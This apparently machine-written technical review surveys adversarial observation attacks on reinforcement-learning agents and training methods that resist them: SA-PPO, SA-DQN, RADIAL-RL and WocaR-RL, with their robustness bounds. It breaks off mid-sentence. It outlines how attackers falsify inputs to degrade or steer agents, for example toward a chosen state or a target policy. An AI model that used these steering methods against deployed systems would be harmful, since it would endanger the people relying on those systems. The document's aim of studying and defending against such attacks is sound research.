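# Robust reinforcement-learning training against targeted and untargeted observation attacks

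## How an attacker alters what an agent sees, and what it may want

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software, called an agent, receives an observation of its surroundings, picks an action, and collects a numerical reward that reflects how well the task is going. Training adjusts the agent so that its actions earn more reward. Such agents play video games, control robots and, in experiments, drive cars. Almost all recent agents choose their actions with a neural network. Neural networks are known to be vulnerable to tiny, carefully designed changes to their input, which can produce large changes in their output.

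*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) gave early evidence that agents share the weakness. Every game-playing agent in its tests was vulnerable to small changes in its input, though how vulnerable depended partly on the training algorithm. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020), Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested an agent that won every game of Pong by 21 points. When an attacker could alter each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range, which no human player would notice, the agent lost every game by 21 points.

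An *observation attack* falsifies what a trained agent observes while the agent is in use, without changing the real situation. Researchers have built a range of training methods to withstand such attacks, but nearly all of them assume the attacker only wants the agent to do badly. Whether the same training also stops an attacker with a more specific goal is much less settled.

### Policies, rewards and returns

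In one test case from Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma's *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation* (2024), a simulated robot arm has to close a window. At each moment the environment is in some state $s$, which includes the positions of the arm and the window. The arm makes a movement, its action $a$, which is followed by a reward $R$ and a new state. If the new state depends only on the current state and action, perhaps with some chance involved, the set-up is a Markov decision process, the standard model of the field. Training produces a *policy*, $\pi$, which is the rule that turns an observation into an action or into probabilities over actions.

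A good policy has to look beyond the next reward, because the arm must travel to the window before it can push. Training therefore aims at the *return*, the total reward over time with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t .$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third as much as an immediate one. An agent's *clean return* is the return it collects with no attacker present. The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on.

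*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the main algorithms into two families, and one kind of agent from each recurs in research on observation attacks. A deep Q-network, or DQN, learns Q-values for a short list of possible actions, such as the buttons of a game controller, and takes the action with the highest value. Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, adjusts the policy directly and suits actions that vary continuously, such as the force in a robot's joint. PPO agents in robot simulations usually output the centre of a bell curve and draw the action from that curve. A false observation changes a DQN agent's behaviour only if it changes which action has the highest value, and the change is then abrupt. With PPO, a small shift in the observation can produce a small shift in the action, and these shifts can add up over many steps.

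### The state-adversarial decision process

To reason about these attacks, Zhang and colleagues added one participant to the Markov decision process and named the result the state-adversarial Markov decision process. Much of the later work builds on it. The trained agent under attack, the *victim*, has a fixed policy $\pi$. The attacker has its own rule, $\nu$, for choosing false observations. One time step runs as follows:

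1. The environment is in the true state $s$.
2. The attacker picks a false observation $\hat{s}$ from a set $B(s)$ of permitted ones.
3. The victim receives $\hat{s}$ in place of $s$ and draws its action from $\pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})$.
4. The environment pays the reward and moves to a new state, and both depend on the true state $s$ and the action.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, points out that a false observation affects the future only if it changes the agent's action at that step. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car that plans its route by GPS. A false reading does not move the car, but it can make the car turn where there is no road and hit a wall. Attacks on the dynamics of the environment, such as a change in friction, instead alter the next state directly, even when the action stays the same.

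The set $B(s)$ is the *perturbation set*. Without some such limit the problem can become trivial, since an attacker who may show the victim anything at all can cut it off from the world entirely. Most experiments use

$$B(s) = \{\hat{s} : \lVert \hat{s} - s \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon\},$$

which means that no single number in the observation may differ from its true value by more than $\varepsilon$, the *budget*. Budgets are hard to compare across tasks. Zhang and colleagues allowed 1/255 for pixels but 0.075 for the normalised sensor readings of a simulated hopping robot, and Yamabe and colleagues allowed 0.3 for the standardised readings of the arm.

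From the environment's side, victim and attacker amount to a single agent with a combined policy, written $\pi \circ \nu$:

$$(\pi \circ \nu)(a \mid s) = \sum_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \nu(\hat{s} \mid s)\, \pi(a \mid \hat{s}).$$

The formula limits the attacker to causing actions that the victim's policy already assigns to some observation in $B(s)$. If the arm would push the window shut at every observation within $\varepsilon$ of the true one, no attacker with that budget can make it pull at that moment. The formula also shows how to build a strong attacker. When the victim's policy is fixed, choosing false observations is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) defines the attacker's state as the true state, its action as the false observation, and its reward as the negative of the victim's.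 A standard algorithm can then train a *learned attacker*, which chooses false observations for their effect over the whole episode.

The defender has a harder problem. In an ordinary Markov decision process, some deterministic policy is optimal from every state. Zhang and colleagues prove that this can fail when an attacker alters the observations. Sometimes a randomised policy does better than any deterministic one, and sometimes no policy is best in every state, because protecting one state lowers the value of another. In their three-state example, the policy that is optimal without an attacker earns no reward once the attacker misreports the states, while a policy that ignores its observations and acts at random still earns some.

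### Attackers who want the victim to fail

Suppose one attacker wants the arm to fail at closing the window and doesn't care how. The arm could freeze, swing past the window or press against the wall. This is an *untargeted attack*, in which the attacker tries to lower the victim's return or merely change its actions, without seeking any particular behaviour.

Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, set out the two common recipes. One picks the false observation that moves the victim's action as far as possible from what it would have been; Zhang and colleagues' version is the maximal action difference attack. The other picks the false observation that leads to the least valuable action:

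$$\hat{s} = \arg\min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} Q(s, \pi(\hat{s})).$$

The victim chooses its action based on the false observation, but the action takes effect in the true state, so the attack must evaluate the action's Q-value in the true state. Zhang and colleagues found that an earlier version of the attack did not do this, and that it succeeded more often once they corrected it.

Both methods treat each time step separately, which wastes much of the attacker's effort. In Pong, for example, the paddle's movements hardly matter while the ball is far away. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) attacked only when the victim strongly preferred one action. On average across five Atari games, attacking a quarter of the time steps did as much damage as attacking all of them.

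Changing the victim's action can even help the victim. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a small grid world in which the paths to the best and worst squares both pass through the same cell and leave it in the same direction. An attacker who changes the action at every step forces the victim off that shared path and so keeps it away from the worst square.

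In their remedy, the attacker first trains a separate "deceptive" policy on the victim's reward with the sign reversed, so that this policy learns to earn as little of that reward as possible. The attacker then chooses false observations that bring the victim's action probabilities as close as possible to those of the deceptive policy. On the simulated hopper, this attack cut the victim's average return from 3,290 to 112. The maximal action difference attack cut it to 1,869 and a learned attacker to 637, although the learned attacker did more damage on another of the four simulated robots.

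Qiaoben and colleagues classify their method as a targeted attack because it aims for a particular action at every step, and they conclude that targeted attacks are stronger than untargeted ones. Judged by its goal, however, their attack is untargeted, because it makes the victim imitate chosen actions only to lower the return. A victim that resisted it would have shown resistance to harm, not to control. Learned attackers also typically pursue an untargeted objective, often the negative of the victim's return, according to *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

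### Attackers who want something in particular

A second attacker wants the arm to open the window. This is a *targeted attack*, and it achieves *steering* when the victim does what the attacker chose. Targeted attacks vary a lot in how much of the victim's behavior they specify.

The narrowest target is a single action. In one experiment in *SEBA* (2025), the attacker tries to push one component of the victim's action, such as the force in one joint, into a chosen interval, and the attack succeeds whenever the component lands there.

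A broader aim is to steer the agent to a chosen state by any route, which Lin and colleagues introduced as the "enchanting attack". Their attacker uses a video-prediction network to forecast what the screen will show after a given series of actions. It samples thousands of series, repeatedly refines those that end closest to the target image, and then crafts a false observation to induce only the first action of the best series. The attacker plans again after each move, so one failed step does not ruin the attempt. In three of five Atari games, the agent came close enough to the target more than 70 percent of the time, for targets up to 40 steps away. The other two games had many randomly moving enemies, which made the predictions less accurate.

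An attacker's broadest aim is to control the victim's whole behaviour. In *CopyCAT* (2019), Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin specify that behaviour as a target policy for the victim to follow from start to finish. Their attacker prepares one faint image mask for each possible action. During play, it checks which action the target policy would take and lays the mask for that action over the screen. Other attacks specify the behaviour with a reward. The survey *The Faults in Our Pi Stars* (2018) reports an early attack that makes an agent trained on one reward pursue an arbitrary different one. *RAT* (2024) derives the target policy from human preferences, while Yamabe and colleagues derive it from a few demonstrations.

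Such control already works outside simulation. In *Test-time Adversarial Takeover*, Yin, Chai and colleagues (2026) gave human operators a small set of image patches that push a robot in different directions, and the operators used them to drive it to destinations they chose. Those robots had learned by imitation, not reinforcement learning, so the result is evidence that such control is practical, but it does not show how well robust reinforcement-learning training would resist it.

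### Why opening the window needs its own measure

Both attackers of the arm solve the same kind of problem. Each looks for the rule $\nu$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi \circ \nu}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t R_{\text{adv}}(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

where $R_{\text{adv}}$ is the *attacker's reward*, a score for how well the victim's behaviour fits the attacker's aim. For the attacker who wants failure, $R_{\text{adv}} = -R$, and the victim's return says everything about how the attack went. For the attacker who wants the window open, $R_{\text{adv}}$ is the reward of the opening task. Yamabe and colleagues stress that this reward is not the closing reward with a minus sign in front. An arm that hangs motionless scores badly at closing, and it does not open anything.

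A low return therefore doesn't prove that an attacker is steering the agent, and steering can happen without one. Yamabe and colleagues imagine an attacker who guides a self-driving car past a particular shop for profit, which need not reduce the car's reward much. Hussenot and colleagues carried out an attack that made the victim copy a policy better than its own at the same game, so the victim's score rose when the attack worked. Anyone who watched only the return would have concluded that the agent was safe, or even improving.

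Making a victim match most of the target policy's actions does not guarantee that it will match the policy's score. In one of Hussenot and colleagues' settings, the victim took the target policy's action 85 percent of the time, but its score never reached the target policy's. A few wrong actions can lead to situations where the rest of the intended behaviour no longer follows. When the attack was strong enough to match more than 99 percent of actions, the scores matched too.

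The attacker's reward is the better measure, but it needs to be compared with the scores of an arm under random noise and of a policy trained on the attacker's task. Yamabe and colleagues report both for arms without robust training. On the task of opening a window, a policy trained to open it scores 4,508, while an arm trained to close it scores 322 under random noise alone. Their best attack raised the closing arm's score only to 566. In the reverse case, where the attacker wanted an arm trained to open the window to close it, the best attack scored 4,505 out of a possible 4,543. They attribute the difference to how far the victim's usual behaviour lies from the behaviour the attacker wants, which fits the limit that the combined policy sets. A low attacker's reward after robust training is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the same attack worked before the training.

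The difference between the two attackers that matters most for defence is that the designer of the arm knows $R$ but not $R_{\text{adv}}$. The designer can therefore train the arm against an attacker who wants to lower $R$.

Some researchers conclude from this that steady actions protect against every attacker, so training should penalise any change of action within the perturbation set (*smoothness regularisation*). Others think training needs to prevent only the changes that lower the agent's return. Still others train the victim against the worst learned attacker they can produce and expect this to protect it against other attackers too, while sceptics answer that robust training covers only the attacks it anticipates. The disagreement is about whether a guaranteed return limits how far an attacker can steer the agent, how robustly trained agents have fared against targeted attacks, and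 how much resistance lowers return when there is no attack.

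## The view that steady actions protect against every attacker

Smoothness regularisation is appealing because the designer of the window-closing arm does not need to know the attacker's goal. False observations affect the outcome only by changing the arm's actions, so if no permitted observation changes those actions much, an attacker who wants the window open has as little influence as one who wants the arm to fail. The designer can also measure how much the actions change without knowing anyone's reward.

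The argument holds exactly for a single action. The *total variation distance* between two sets of action probabilities, $D_{TV}$, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same action or group of actions. Suppose that no permitted false observation moves the arm's action probabilities more than 0.01 from those at the true observation, measured by $D_{TV}$. Then, for any interval an attacker chooses, the attack can raise the probability that the force in one joint lands there by at most one percentage point.

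An attacker who wants to induce a whole behaviour can attack over many steps, and small shifts in the agent's actions can add up. The theory behind smoothness regularisation is mostly about how fast these shifts can accumulate.

### One bound for every aim

The central result is Theorem 5 in the 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues. Let $V_\pi(s)$ be the victim's expected return from state $s$ with no attacker, and let $\tilde V_{\pi\circ\nu^*}(s)$ be its expected return under $\nu^*$, the permitted attacker that does the most damage. Then

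$$\max_s \big\{V_\pi(s) - \tilde V_{\pi\circ\nu^*}(s)\big\} \le \alpha \, \max_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s), \pi(\cdot\mid \hat s)\big),$$

$$\alpha = 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] \max |R| .$$

The left side is the largest reduction in the victim's expected return that any attacker with this perturbation set can cause. The distance on the right is the maximum over all states and all false observations permitted in each state. If that distance is zero, the attacker cannot lower the victim's expected return.

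To prove this, Zhang and colleagues treat the attacked victim as an ordinary agent following a second policy, and apply a known inequality for the difference in return between two policies. The inequality has one term for the reward lost by acting differently in the states the original policy visits, and another for the different states those actions lead to. Zhang and colleagues replace the reward in both terms with its largest absolute value, which is the only property of the reward the proof uses.

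Zhang and colleagues state the theorem only for the victim's own reward, but the same proof works for any reward of limited size. Put $-R_{\text{adv}}$ in place of $R$. The attacker who does the most damage to a return built from $-R_{\text{adv}}$ is the one who collects the most of the attacker's reward. If $J_{\text{adv}}$ stands for the expected discounted total of that reward, the theorem becomes

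$$J_{\text{adv}}(\pi\circ\nu) - J_{\text{adv}}(\pi) \le 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] \max |R_{\text{adv}}| \, \max_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s), \pi(\cdot\mid \hat s)\big)$$

for every permitted attacker $\nu$. The distance on the right is the same number as before. A designer who makes it small enough therefore limits steering towards every aim at once, including aims that nobody has thought of. What the bound limits is the attacker's gain from the attack, so it offers no protection where the victim's normal behaviour already suits the attacker. If a car's usual route goes past the shop, nobody needs to attack it.

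Yamabe and colleagues, however, write that the older theory's guarantees cover only attacks on the victim's return and do not directly extend to targeted attacks. This is true of Theorem 5 as Zhang and colleagues worded it, but the substitution extends the mathematics to targeted attacks in one line. Yamabe and colleagues make similar substitutions. To show that a learned attacker can pursue any reward, they take Zhang and colleagues' proof for an attacker who minimises the return and replace $-R$ with an arbitrary reward. They also note that setting the attacker's reward to $-R$ turns their own training objective into a standard defence of the return.

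They do add something with a theorem of their own, Theorem 6.1 in the paper, which Yamabe and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{KL}$, another measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, which is zero when they are identical and has no upper limit. If $\Delta J_{\text{adv}}$ is the attacker's gain and $\bar R_{\text{adv}}$ is the largest size of the attacker's reward, then

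$$\left(\frac{\Delta J_{\text{adv}}}{\sqrt{2}\,\bar R_{\text{adv}}}\right)^2 \le \sum_{t\ge 0} \frac{\gamma^t}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^t_\pi}\Big[D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,(\pi\circ\nu)(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big],$$

where $d^t_\pi$ is the distribution of states that the victim reaches at step $t$ with no attacker present.

Theorem 5 depends on the worst state, so a single state where actions change sharply can weaken the bound even if the victim never visits it. Theorem 6.1 averages over states from clean runs, which a designer can sample. It also gives early steps more weight, because a shift in the first few actions can affect everything that follows. Yamabe and colleagues built a time-discounted training method on that weighting.

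### Training for steadiness

Simply attacking an agent while it learns, in an attempt to make its actions steady, worked badly in the 2020 experiments. Zhang and colleagues trained a PPO agent to control the simulated hopper while an attacker falsified half of its observations. Even when nobody attacked it after training, the agent earned a return of 174, compared with 3,168 for an ordinary PPO agent.

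They therefore let the agent learn from true observations and added a penalty for unsteadiness. They called the resulting methods SA-PPO and SA-DQN, where SA stands for "state-adversarial". A round of SA-PPO training on a robot goes like this:

1. The current policy controls the robot for 2,048 steps, with no attacker.
2. For each state $s$ that the robot visited, the algorithm looks for the false observation in $B(s)$ that moves the action probabilities furthest, as measured by KL divergence.
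3. It adds up these largest divergences, multiplies the sum by a weight $\kappa$, and adds the result to the usual PPO loss.
4. It adjusts the network to reduce the total, and the next round starts with the new policy.

Total variation distance is awkward to compute for most distributions, but it never exceeds $\sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$, so reducing the divergence reduces a ceiling on the distance. For a PPO agent that draws its action from a bell curve with centre $\mu$ and a fixed covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the divergence has a simple form:

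$$D_{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(\mu(\hat s) - \mu(s)\big)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \big(\mu(\hat s) - \mu(s)\big).$$

This is half the squared shift of the centre, measured in units of the policy's spread. The budget $\varepsilon$ grows from zero to its full size over the first three quarters of training. Zhang and colleagues tried six values of $\kappa$ between 0.003 and 1.

The penalty is a sum over visited states, while Theorem 5 concerns the worst state. SA-PPO training therefore encourages a smaller distance, in line with the theorem, but doesn't ensure that the distance is small in every state.

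For a DQN agent, the penalty only has to stop false observations from putting another action on top. Let $a^*(s)$ be the agent's preferred action at the true observation. The SA-DQN penalty is

$$\sum_s \max\Big\{ \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \max_{a \ne a^*(s)} \big[ Q(\hat s, a) - Q(\hat s, a^*(s)) \big],\; -c \Big\},$$

where $c$ is a small positive constant. The square bracket contains the lead of a rival action over the preferred one, and the two inner maximisations pick the strongest rival at the false observation that favours it most. Training reduces the penalty until the preferred action is ahead by at least $c$ throughout $B(s)$. Beyond that point a larger lead makes no difference, and for this reason researchers call the penalty a hinge. It holds the agent to its own current choice, whether or not that choice is any good, so Zhang and colleagues trained the Atari agents without it for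 the first 1.5 million of 6 million steps.

The search for the worst false observation is the most computationally demanding part of both penalties. In SA-PPO the search starts at the true observation, where the divergence and its gradient are both zero, so an ordinary gradient method would never move. One solution is *Langevin dynamics*, which adds random noise to each gradient step. Zhang and colleagues use ten such steps and move the result back into $B(s)$ whenever it falls outside. For SA-DQN they use ordinary projected gradient steps. Either search can miss the worst observation, which makes the penalty too low.

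*Convex relaxation* instead gives an upper bound on the maximum. The exact maximum is hard to compute because of the network's non-linear units, so the method replaces the curve relating each unit's input to its output with a simpler region that contains the curve, such as the area between two straight lines. The relaxed problem allows everything the real network can do and more, so its maximum is never below the true one. Pushing this bound down during training forces the true maximum down as well. After training, the same calculation can prove that a particular action will not change within the perturbation set, or will change only by a limited amount.

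The relaxation that needs the least computation is *interval bound propagation*, which calculates a lower and an upper limit for every unit, layer by layer. It treats units as independent when they are not. For example, if one unit outputs $x$ and another outputs $-x$, with $x$ between 0 and 1, their sum is always 0, but the intervals only limit it to between −1 and 1. Such errors grow from layer to layer, and training on interval bounds alone can be unstable. Zhang and colleagues combined the intervals with a tighter method that works backwards from the output. An Atari agent took about 15 hours to train without the penalty, 40 with gradient search and 50 with convex relaxation.

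### How steady the actions have to be

At a discount factor of 0.99, the constant $\alpha$ in Theorem 5 is 19,802 times the largest reward. The discounted return lies between −100 and +100 times the largest reward, so no attack can change it by more than 200 times that reward. Theorem 5 improves on this trivial limit only if the total variation distance is below about 0.01. For a single action drawn from a normal distribution, this requires the attack to shift the mean by less than about 2.5 percent of the standard deviation. The threshold is the same for steering, because both the bound and the range of possible returns scale with the attacker's reward.

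A rough calculation shows where the large constant comes from. At a distance of $\delta$, the attacker can change the action at each step with probability at most $\delta$. In the worst environment, one changed action could lower the future return by its whole range, which is 200 times the largest reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, about 100 steps count. Multiplying the loss per changed action by $\delta$ and the number of steps gives $20{,}000\,\delta$ times the largest reward. The published proof omits a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ from one term, and restoring it raises the constant from 19,802 to exactly 20,000.

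A better proof would not improve Theorem 5's bound much for an environment where a single mistake is irreversible. If the attacker can cause a mistake with a probability of 1 percent at each step, the chance of at least one mistake in a hundred steps is 63 percent. In most tasks, though, the agent can recover more easily. For example, a robot arm that moves slightly too far to the left can usually correct itself a moment later. Theorem 5 does not account for how easily the agent can recover, so an agent may do far better than the bound suggests.

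Theorem 6.1 needs more care because Yamabe and colleagues use two scales for return. Their main text defines it as the plain discounted sum, but their proof multiplies that sum by $1-\gamma$, which shrinks the possible range from 200 times the largest reward to twice the largest reward. The inequality holds on the smaller scale. If the divergence is $k$ at every step, the right side is $k/(1-\gamma)^2$, or $10{,}000k$, and the attacker's gain is at most $141\sqrt{k}$ times the largest reward. This bound is below the full range of 2 only if $k$ is under 0.0002. Applying the inequality to the plain sum would wrongly compare $141\sqrt{k}$ with 200 and give a threshold of 2, which is 10,000 times too high.

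The inequality is also looser than necessary. The victim's states and actions at step $t$, with and without the attack, can differ by at most the sum of the divergences up to that step. Averaging these sums over time with weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ gives $\sum_t \gamma^t k$ on the right side, without the extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. The threshold then rises to 0.02, which allows the centre of a bell curve to shift by a fifth of its standard deviation.

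Training in 2020 did not come close to either threshold. Zhang and colleagues used interval bounds to compute a ceiling on the KL divergence for their SA-PPO agents, which was 0.123 for the hopper, 0.098 for a two-legged walker and 3.5 for a simulated humanoid. These ceilings are far below those for ordinary PPO agents, which were about 32, 32 and 925,000. But the hopper's ceiling is still about 600 times the threshold from Theorem 6.1 as published, and six times the sharper one. It corresponds to a total variation distance of up to 0.25, while Theorem 5 requires 0.01. The agents' real sensitivity may be lower than these ceilings, but nobody can rely on a guarantee that assumes it is.

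For a DQN agent, the total variation distance is 0 if the top action stays the same and 1 if it changes. Theorem 5 therefore guarantees complete protection if no permitted observation can change any action, but guarantees nothing if the action can change in even one state. Zhang and colleagues reached the first case on Pong. They proved that no attack within the budget could change the action in any frame of their test games, so no attacker with that budget could have changed how the agent played those games, whatever the attacker's aim.

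Outside such cases, the theory explains why smoothness regularisation should help against both targeted and untargeted attackers, since the agent's sensitivity to changes in its observations limits what either can do. It does not show that an agent with moderately steady actions will resist either attacker, which has to be tested by experiment.

### How the agents fared against untargeted attacks

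The first results were impressive, particularly on Atari games. In Pong, an attack that could change each pixel by up to 1/255 made an ordinary agent lose every game, while SA-DQN still won every game by 21 points. On Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, the attack cut an ordinary agent's score from 34 to 0, while SA-DQN trained with convex relaxation scored 30 with or without the attack. On BankHeist, the ordinary agent's score fell from 1,308 to 56, and SA-DQN's only from 1,235 to 1,232. When Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker 50 search steps instead of 10, the SA-DQN agents' scores did not fall any further.

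When SA-DQN was trained with gradient search, its RoadRunner score dropped from 34,032 to 20,402 under attack, while the score of the version trained with convex relaxation did not drop. One plausible reason is that the search missed the worst observations during training and the attacker later found some of them.

On the robots, by contrast, Langevin dynamics produced more robust agents than convex relaxation. Results were best on the humanoid, where the strongest of five attacks cut the return of an ordinary PPO agent from 5,271 to 884, that of an SA-PPO agent trained with Langevin dynamics only from 6,624 to 6,074, and that of one trained with convex relaxation from 6,401 to 4,690. SA-PPO helped much less on the hopper, where the ordinary agent's return fell from 3,168 to 733, and those of the two SA-PPO agents fell from about 3,500 to 1,403 and from about 3,700 to 1,224. Because training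 results vary a lot from run to run, Zhang and colleagues repeated each training at least 15 times, and the typical SA-PPO agent was clearly more robust than the typical PPO agent.

All of these attacks used hand-designed rules to choose each false observation. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested SA-PPO against a learned attacker. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) then introduced a stronger attack called PA-AD. In PA-AD, a learned "director" decides which way to push the victim's action, and an "actor" computes the permitted observation that pushes it furthest that way. The director works with only a handful of action components, whereas an ordinary learned attacker has to choose every number in the observation. But PA-AD needs access to the victim's network.

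These are the average returns of SA-PPO agents trained with convex relaxation, with the return of an ordinary PPO agent under PA-AD for comparison:

| Robot | SA-PPO, no attack | SA-PPO, best attack of 2020 | SA-PPO, learned attacker | SA-PPO, PA-AD | Ordinary PPO, PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,705 | 1,224 | 1,076 | 856 | 160 |
| Walker | 4,487 | 2,076 | 2,908 | 1,042 | 804 |
| Half-cheetah | 3,632 | not tested | 3,028 | 2,512 | −356 |

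The walker's case is the most sobering, because a stronger attack remained to be found even after the learned attacker did less damage than the best attack of 2020. PA-AD then cut the robustly trained walker's return under attack to half the earlier figure, almost down to the ordinary walker's level. The half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, kept more than two thirds of its return, but without an attack it earned only about half as much as an ordinary PPO agent.

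The drop in return matters for steering too, because on the robots PA-AD works by choosing a target action at each step and pushing the victim's action as close to it as the budget allows. The director in these tests chose targets that would lower the return, but an attacker with another aim could use the same method. PA-AD's success means that SA-PPO leaves the attacker enough control over the actions to do serious harm. That much control may still not be enough to make a robot arm open a window, which usually takes a long series of particular movements. Yamabe and colleagues later tested this directly.

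Even with less strict thresholds, the two theorems could not have guaranteed a better outcome in the PA-AD tests on robots, because the victims always took the mean of their normal distribution over actions instead of sampling from it. This makes the policy deterministic, so the total variation distance is 1 whenever the action changes at all. Zhang and colleagues faced the same problem in their 2020 paper with DDPG, an algorithm that learns deterministic continuous actions, and addressed it by adding random noise to each action. The part of the theory that depends on this noise does not apply to an agent that stops adding it once deployed.

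Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue that a heavier smoothness penalty gives only limited protection against stronger attacks, because an agent can be vulnerable for two separate reasons. Its neural network may react sharply to tiny changes in the input, which smoothness regularisation addresses. But the policy itself may also be fragile, even when no neural network is involved. Their example is an agent that crosses a small grid containing traps, using an exact table of the best action in each cell. The attacker can only report a neighbouring cell in place of the true one, yet it can make the agent walk into a trap repeatedly.

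A perfectly steady agent, one that acts the same way in any two neighbouring cells, would act the same way everywhere on this grid because all the cells connect. It would be useless because it could not respond to its position. A smoothness penalty interferes with the task wherever two states within the attack budget of each other call for different actions. For example, when Zhang and colleagues raised $\kappa$ to 1 on the hopper, the agent's return without any attack fell to 1,436, less than half that of an ordinary PPO agent. No value of $\kappa$ they tried made it as robust as agents trained against a learned attacker.

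## The view that only costly changes of action need preventing

A smoothness penalty discourages every change of action, including changes that don't affect the task, such as moving the paddle in Pong while the ball is far away. Training a network to keep its choice of action in such frames uses computing time and part of the network's limited capacity on decisions that don't matter.

On the alternative view, training should stop an attacker from replacing a good action with one that leads to clearly less reward, but it need not prevent swaps between actions that lead to about the same reward.

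### Weighting each change by what it costs

Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, turned this idea into a training method called RADIAL-RL. It combines two losses:

$$L = \kappa\,L_{\text{task}} + (1-\kappa)\,L_{\text{pen}} .$$

$L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary loss of the learning algorithm, and $L_{\text{pen}}$ is a penalty for vulnerability to false observations. The weight $\kappa$ lies between 0 and 1 and was 0.8 for the DQN agents that played Atari games.

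In RADIAL-DQN, the penalty starts from interval bound propagation, which gives a lower limit $\underline{Q}$ and an upper limit $\overline{Q}$ for the Q-value of each action over the whole perturbation set. If the lower limit of the preferred action is above the upper limit of every other action, no permitted observation can change the agent's choice. If two ranges overlap, one might. The penalty is

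$$L_{\text{pen}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_y Q_{\text{diff}}(s,y)\cdot \text{Ovl}(s,y,\varepsilon)\Big],$$

$$Q_{\text{diff}}(s,y) = \max\big(0,\; Q(s,a)-Q(s,y)\big),$$

$$\text{Ovl}(s,y,\varepsilon) = \max\big(0,\; \overline{Q}(s,y,\varepsilon)-\underline{Q}(s,a,\varepsilon)+\tfrac12 Q_{\text{diff}}(s,y)\big).$$

Here $a$ is the action the agent took and $y$ runs over the possible actions. The overlap term includes a safety margin of half the gap between the two Q-values, so it can be positive even when the ranges do not touch. Multiplying by $Q_{\text{diff}}$ penalizes overlap heavily when the other action is much worse and lightly when it is nearly as good. Oikarinen and colleagues chose this deliberately, because they see no problem with an attack that makes the agent take a different but equally good action.

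The size of the margin matters a lot. With no margin, the agents did not become robust enough. On RoadRunner without an attack, agents scored 44,495 with a margin of half the gap, 20,385 with a quarter, and 4,870 with three quarters.

Oikarinen and colleagues also object to the fixed margin in the SA-DQN hinge, which they report as 1. If the true values of two actions differ by less than 1, the network can satisfy the hinge only by overestimating the preferred action's value or underestimating the other's. In the Freeway episode they examined, SA-DQN consistently overestimated its Q-values.

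The overlap penalty needs a separate output for each action, so it does not work for continuous actions. RADIAL-PPO instead minimises an upper bound on the ordinary PPO loss under attack. PPO scores each action it tried by its *advantage*, how much better the action did than the policy's average in that state. If the advantage is positive, RADIAL-PPO uses the lowest probability that any permitted observation could give the action; if it is negative, it uses the highest. Training then makes good actions likely and bad ones unlikely under every permitted observation. The loss multiplies this probability by the advantage, so actions close to average again have little effect on it.

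### Counting the attacks still to come

An ordinary Q-value assumes that the agent will follow its policy undisturbed after the next action. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, illustrate the problem with this assumption using an agent that can walk home by two routes, one of them near a bomb. Both routes are safe without an attacker, but under attack a single small deviation on the route near the bomb can be fatal, even if the network reacts only mildly to false observations.

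Their method, worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning or WocaR-RL, therefore estimates what an action is worth if the attacks continue. It begins with the set of actions that an attacker can induce in a state:

$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{adv}}(s,\pi) = \{a : \pi(\hat s)=a \text{ for some } \hat s \in B(s)\}.$$

The worst-case Q-value, $\underline{Q}^{\pi}$, then satisfies

$$\underline{Q}^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \min_{a' \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{adv}}(s',\pi)} \underline{Q}^{\pi}(s',a')\Big].$$

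This equation resembles the one in standard Q-learning, except that it uses the value of the worst action the attacker can induce in the next state instead of the value of the best available action. Liang and colleagues prove that its solution is the victim's expected return under the most damaging permitted attacker.

A second network learns these values while the agent trains. For a game-playing agent, one update works as follows:

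1. The algorithm draws a recorded step from memory, with its state, action, reward and next state.
2. Interval bounds show which actions a false observation might bring to the top in the next state.
3. The algorithm picks the action in that set with the lowest worst-case value.
4. It moves its estimate for the recorded action towards the reward plus $\gamma$ times that lowest value.

Nobody has to train or run an attacker, because every step comes from the agent's own experience. The interval bounds may include actions that no attacker could induce, which makes the estimate pessimistic. Even so, the estimate is the output of a trained network, so it can guide training but cannot prove anything about the finished agent.

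WocaR-RL uses the estimate to favour actions that do well both without an attack and in the worst case. It also keeps a smoothness penalty, but multiplies it in each state by

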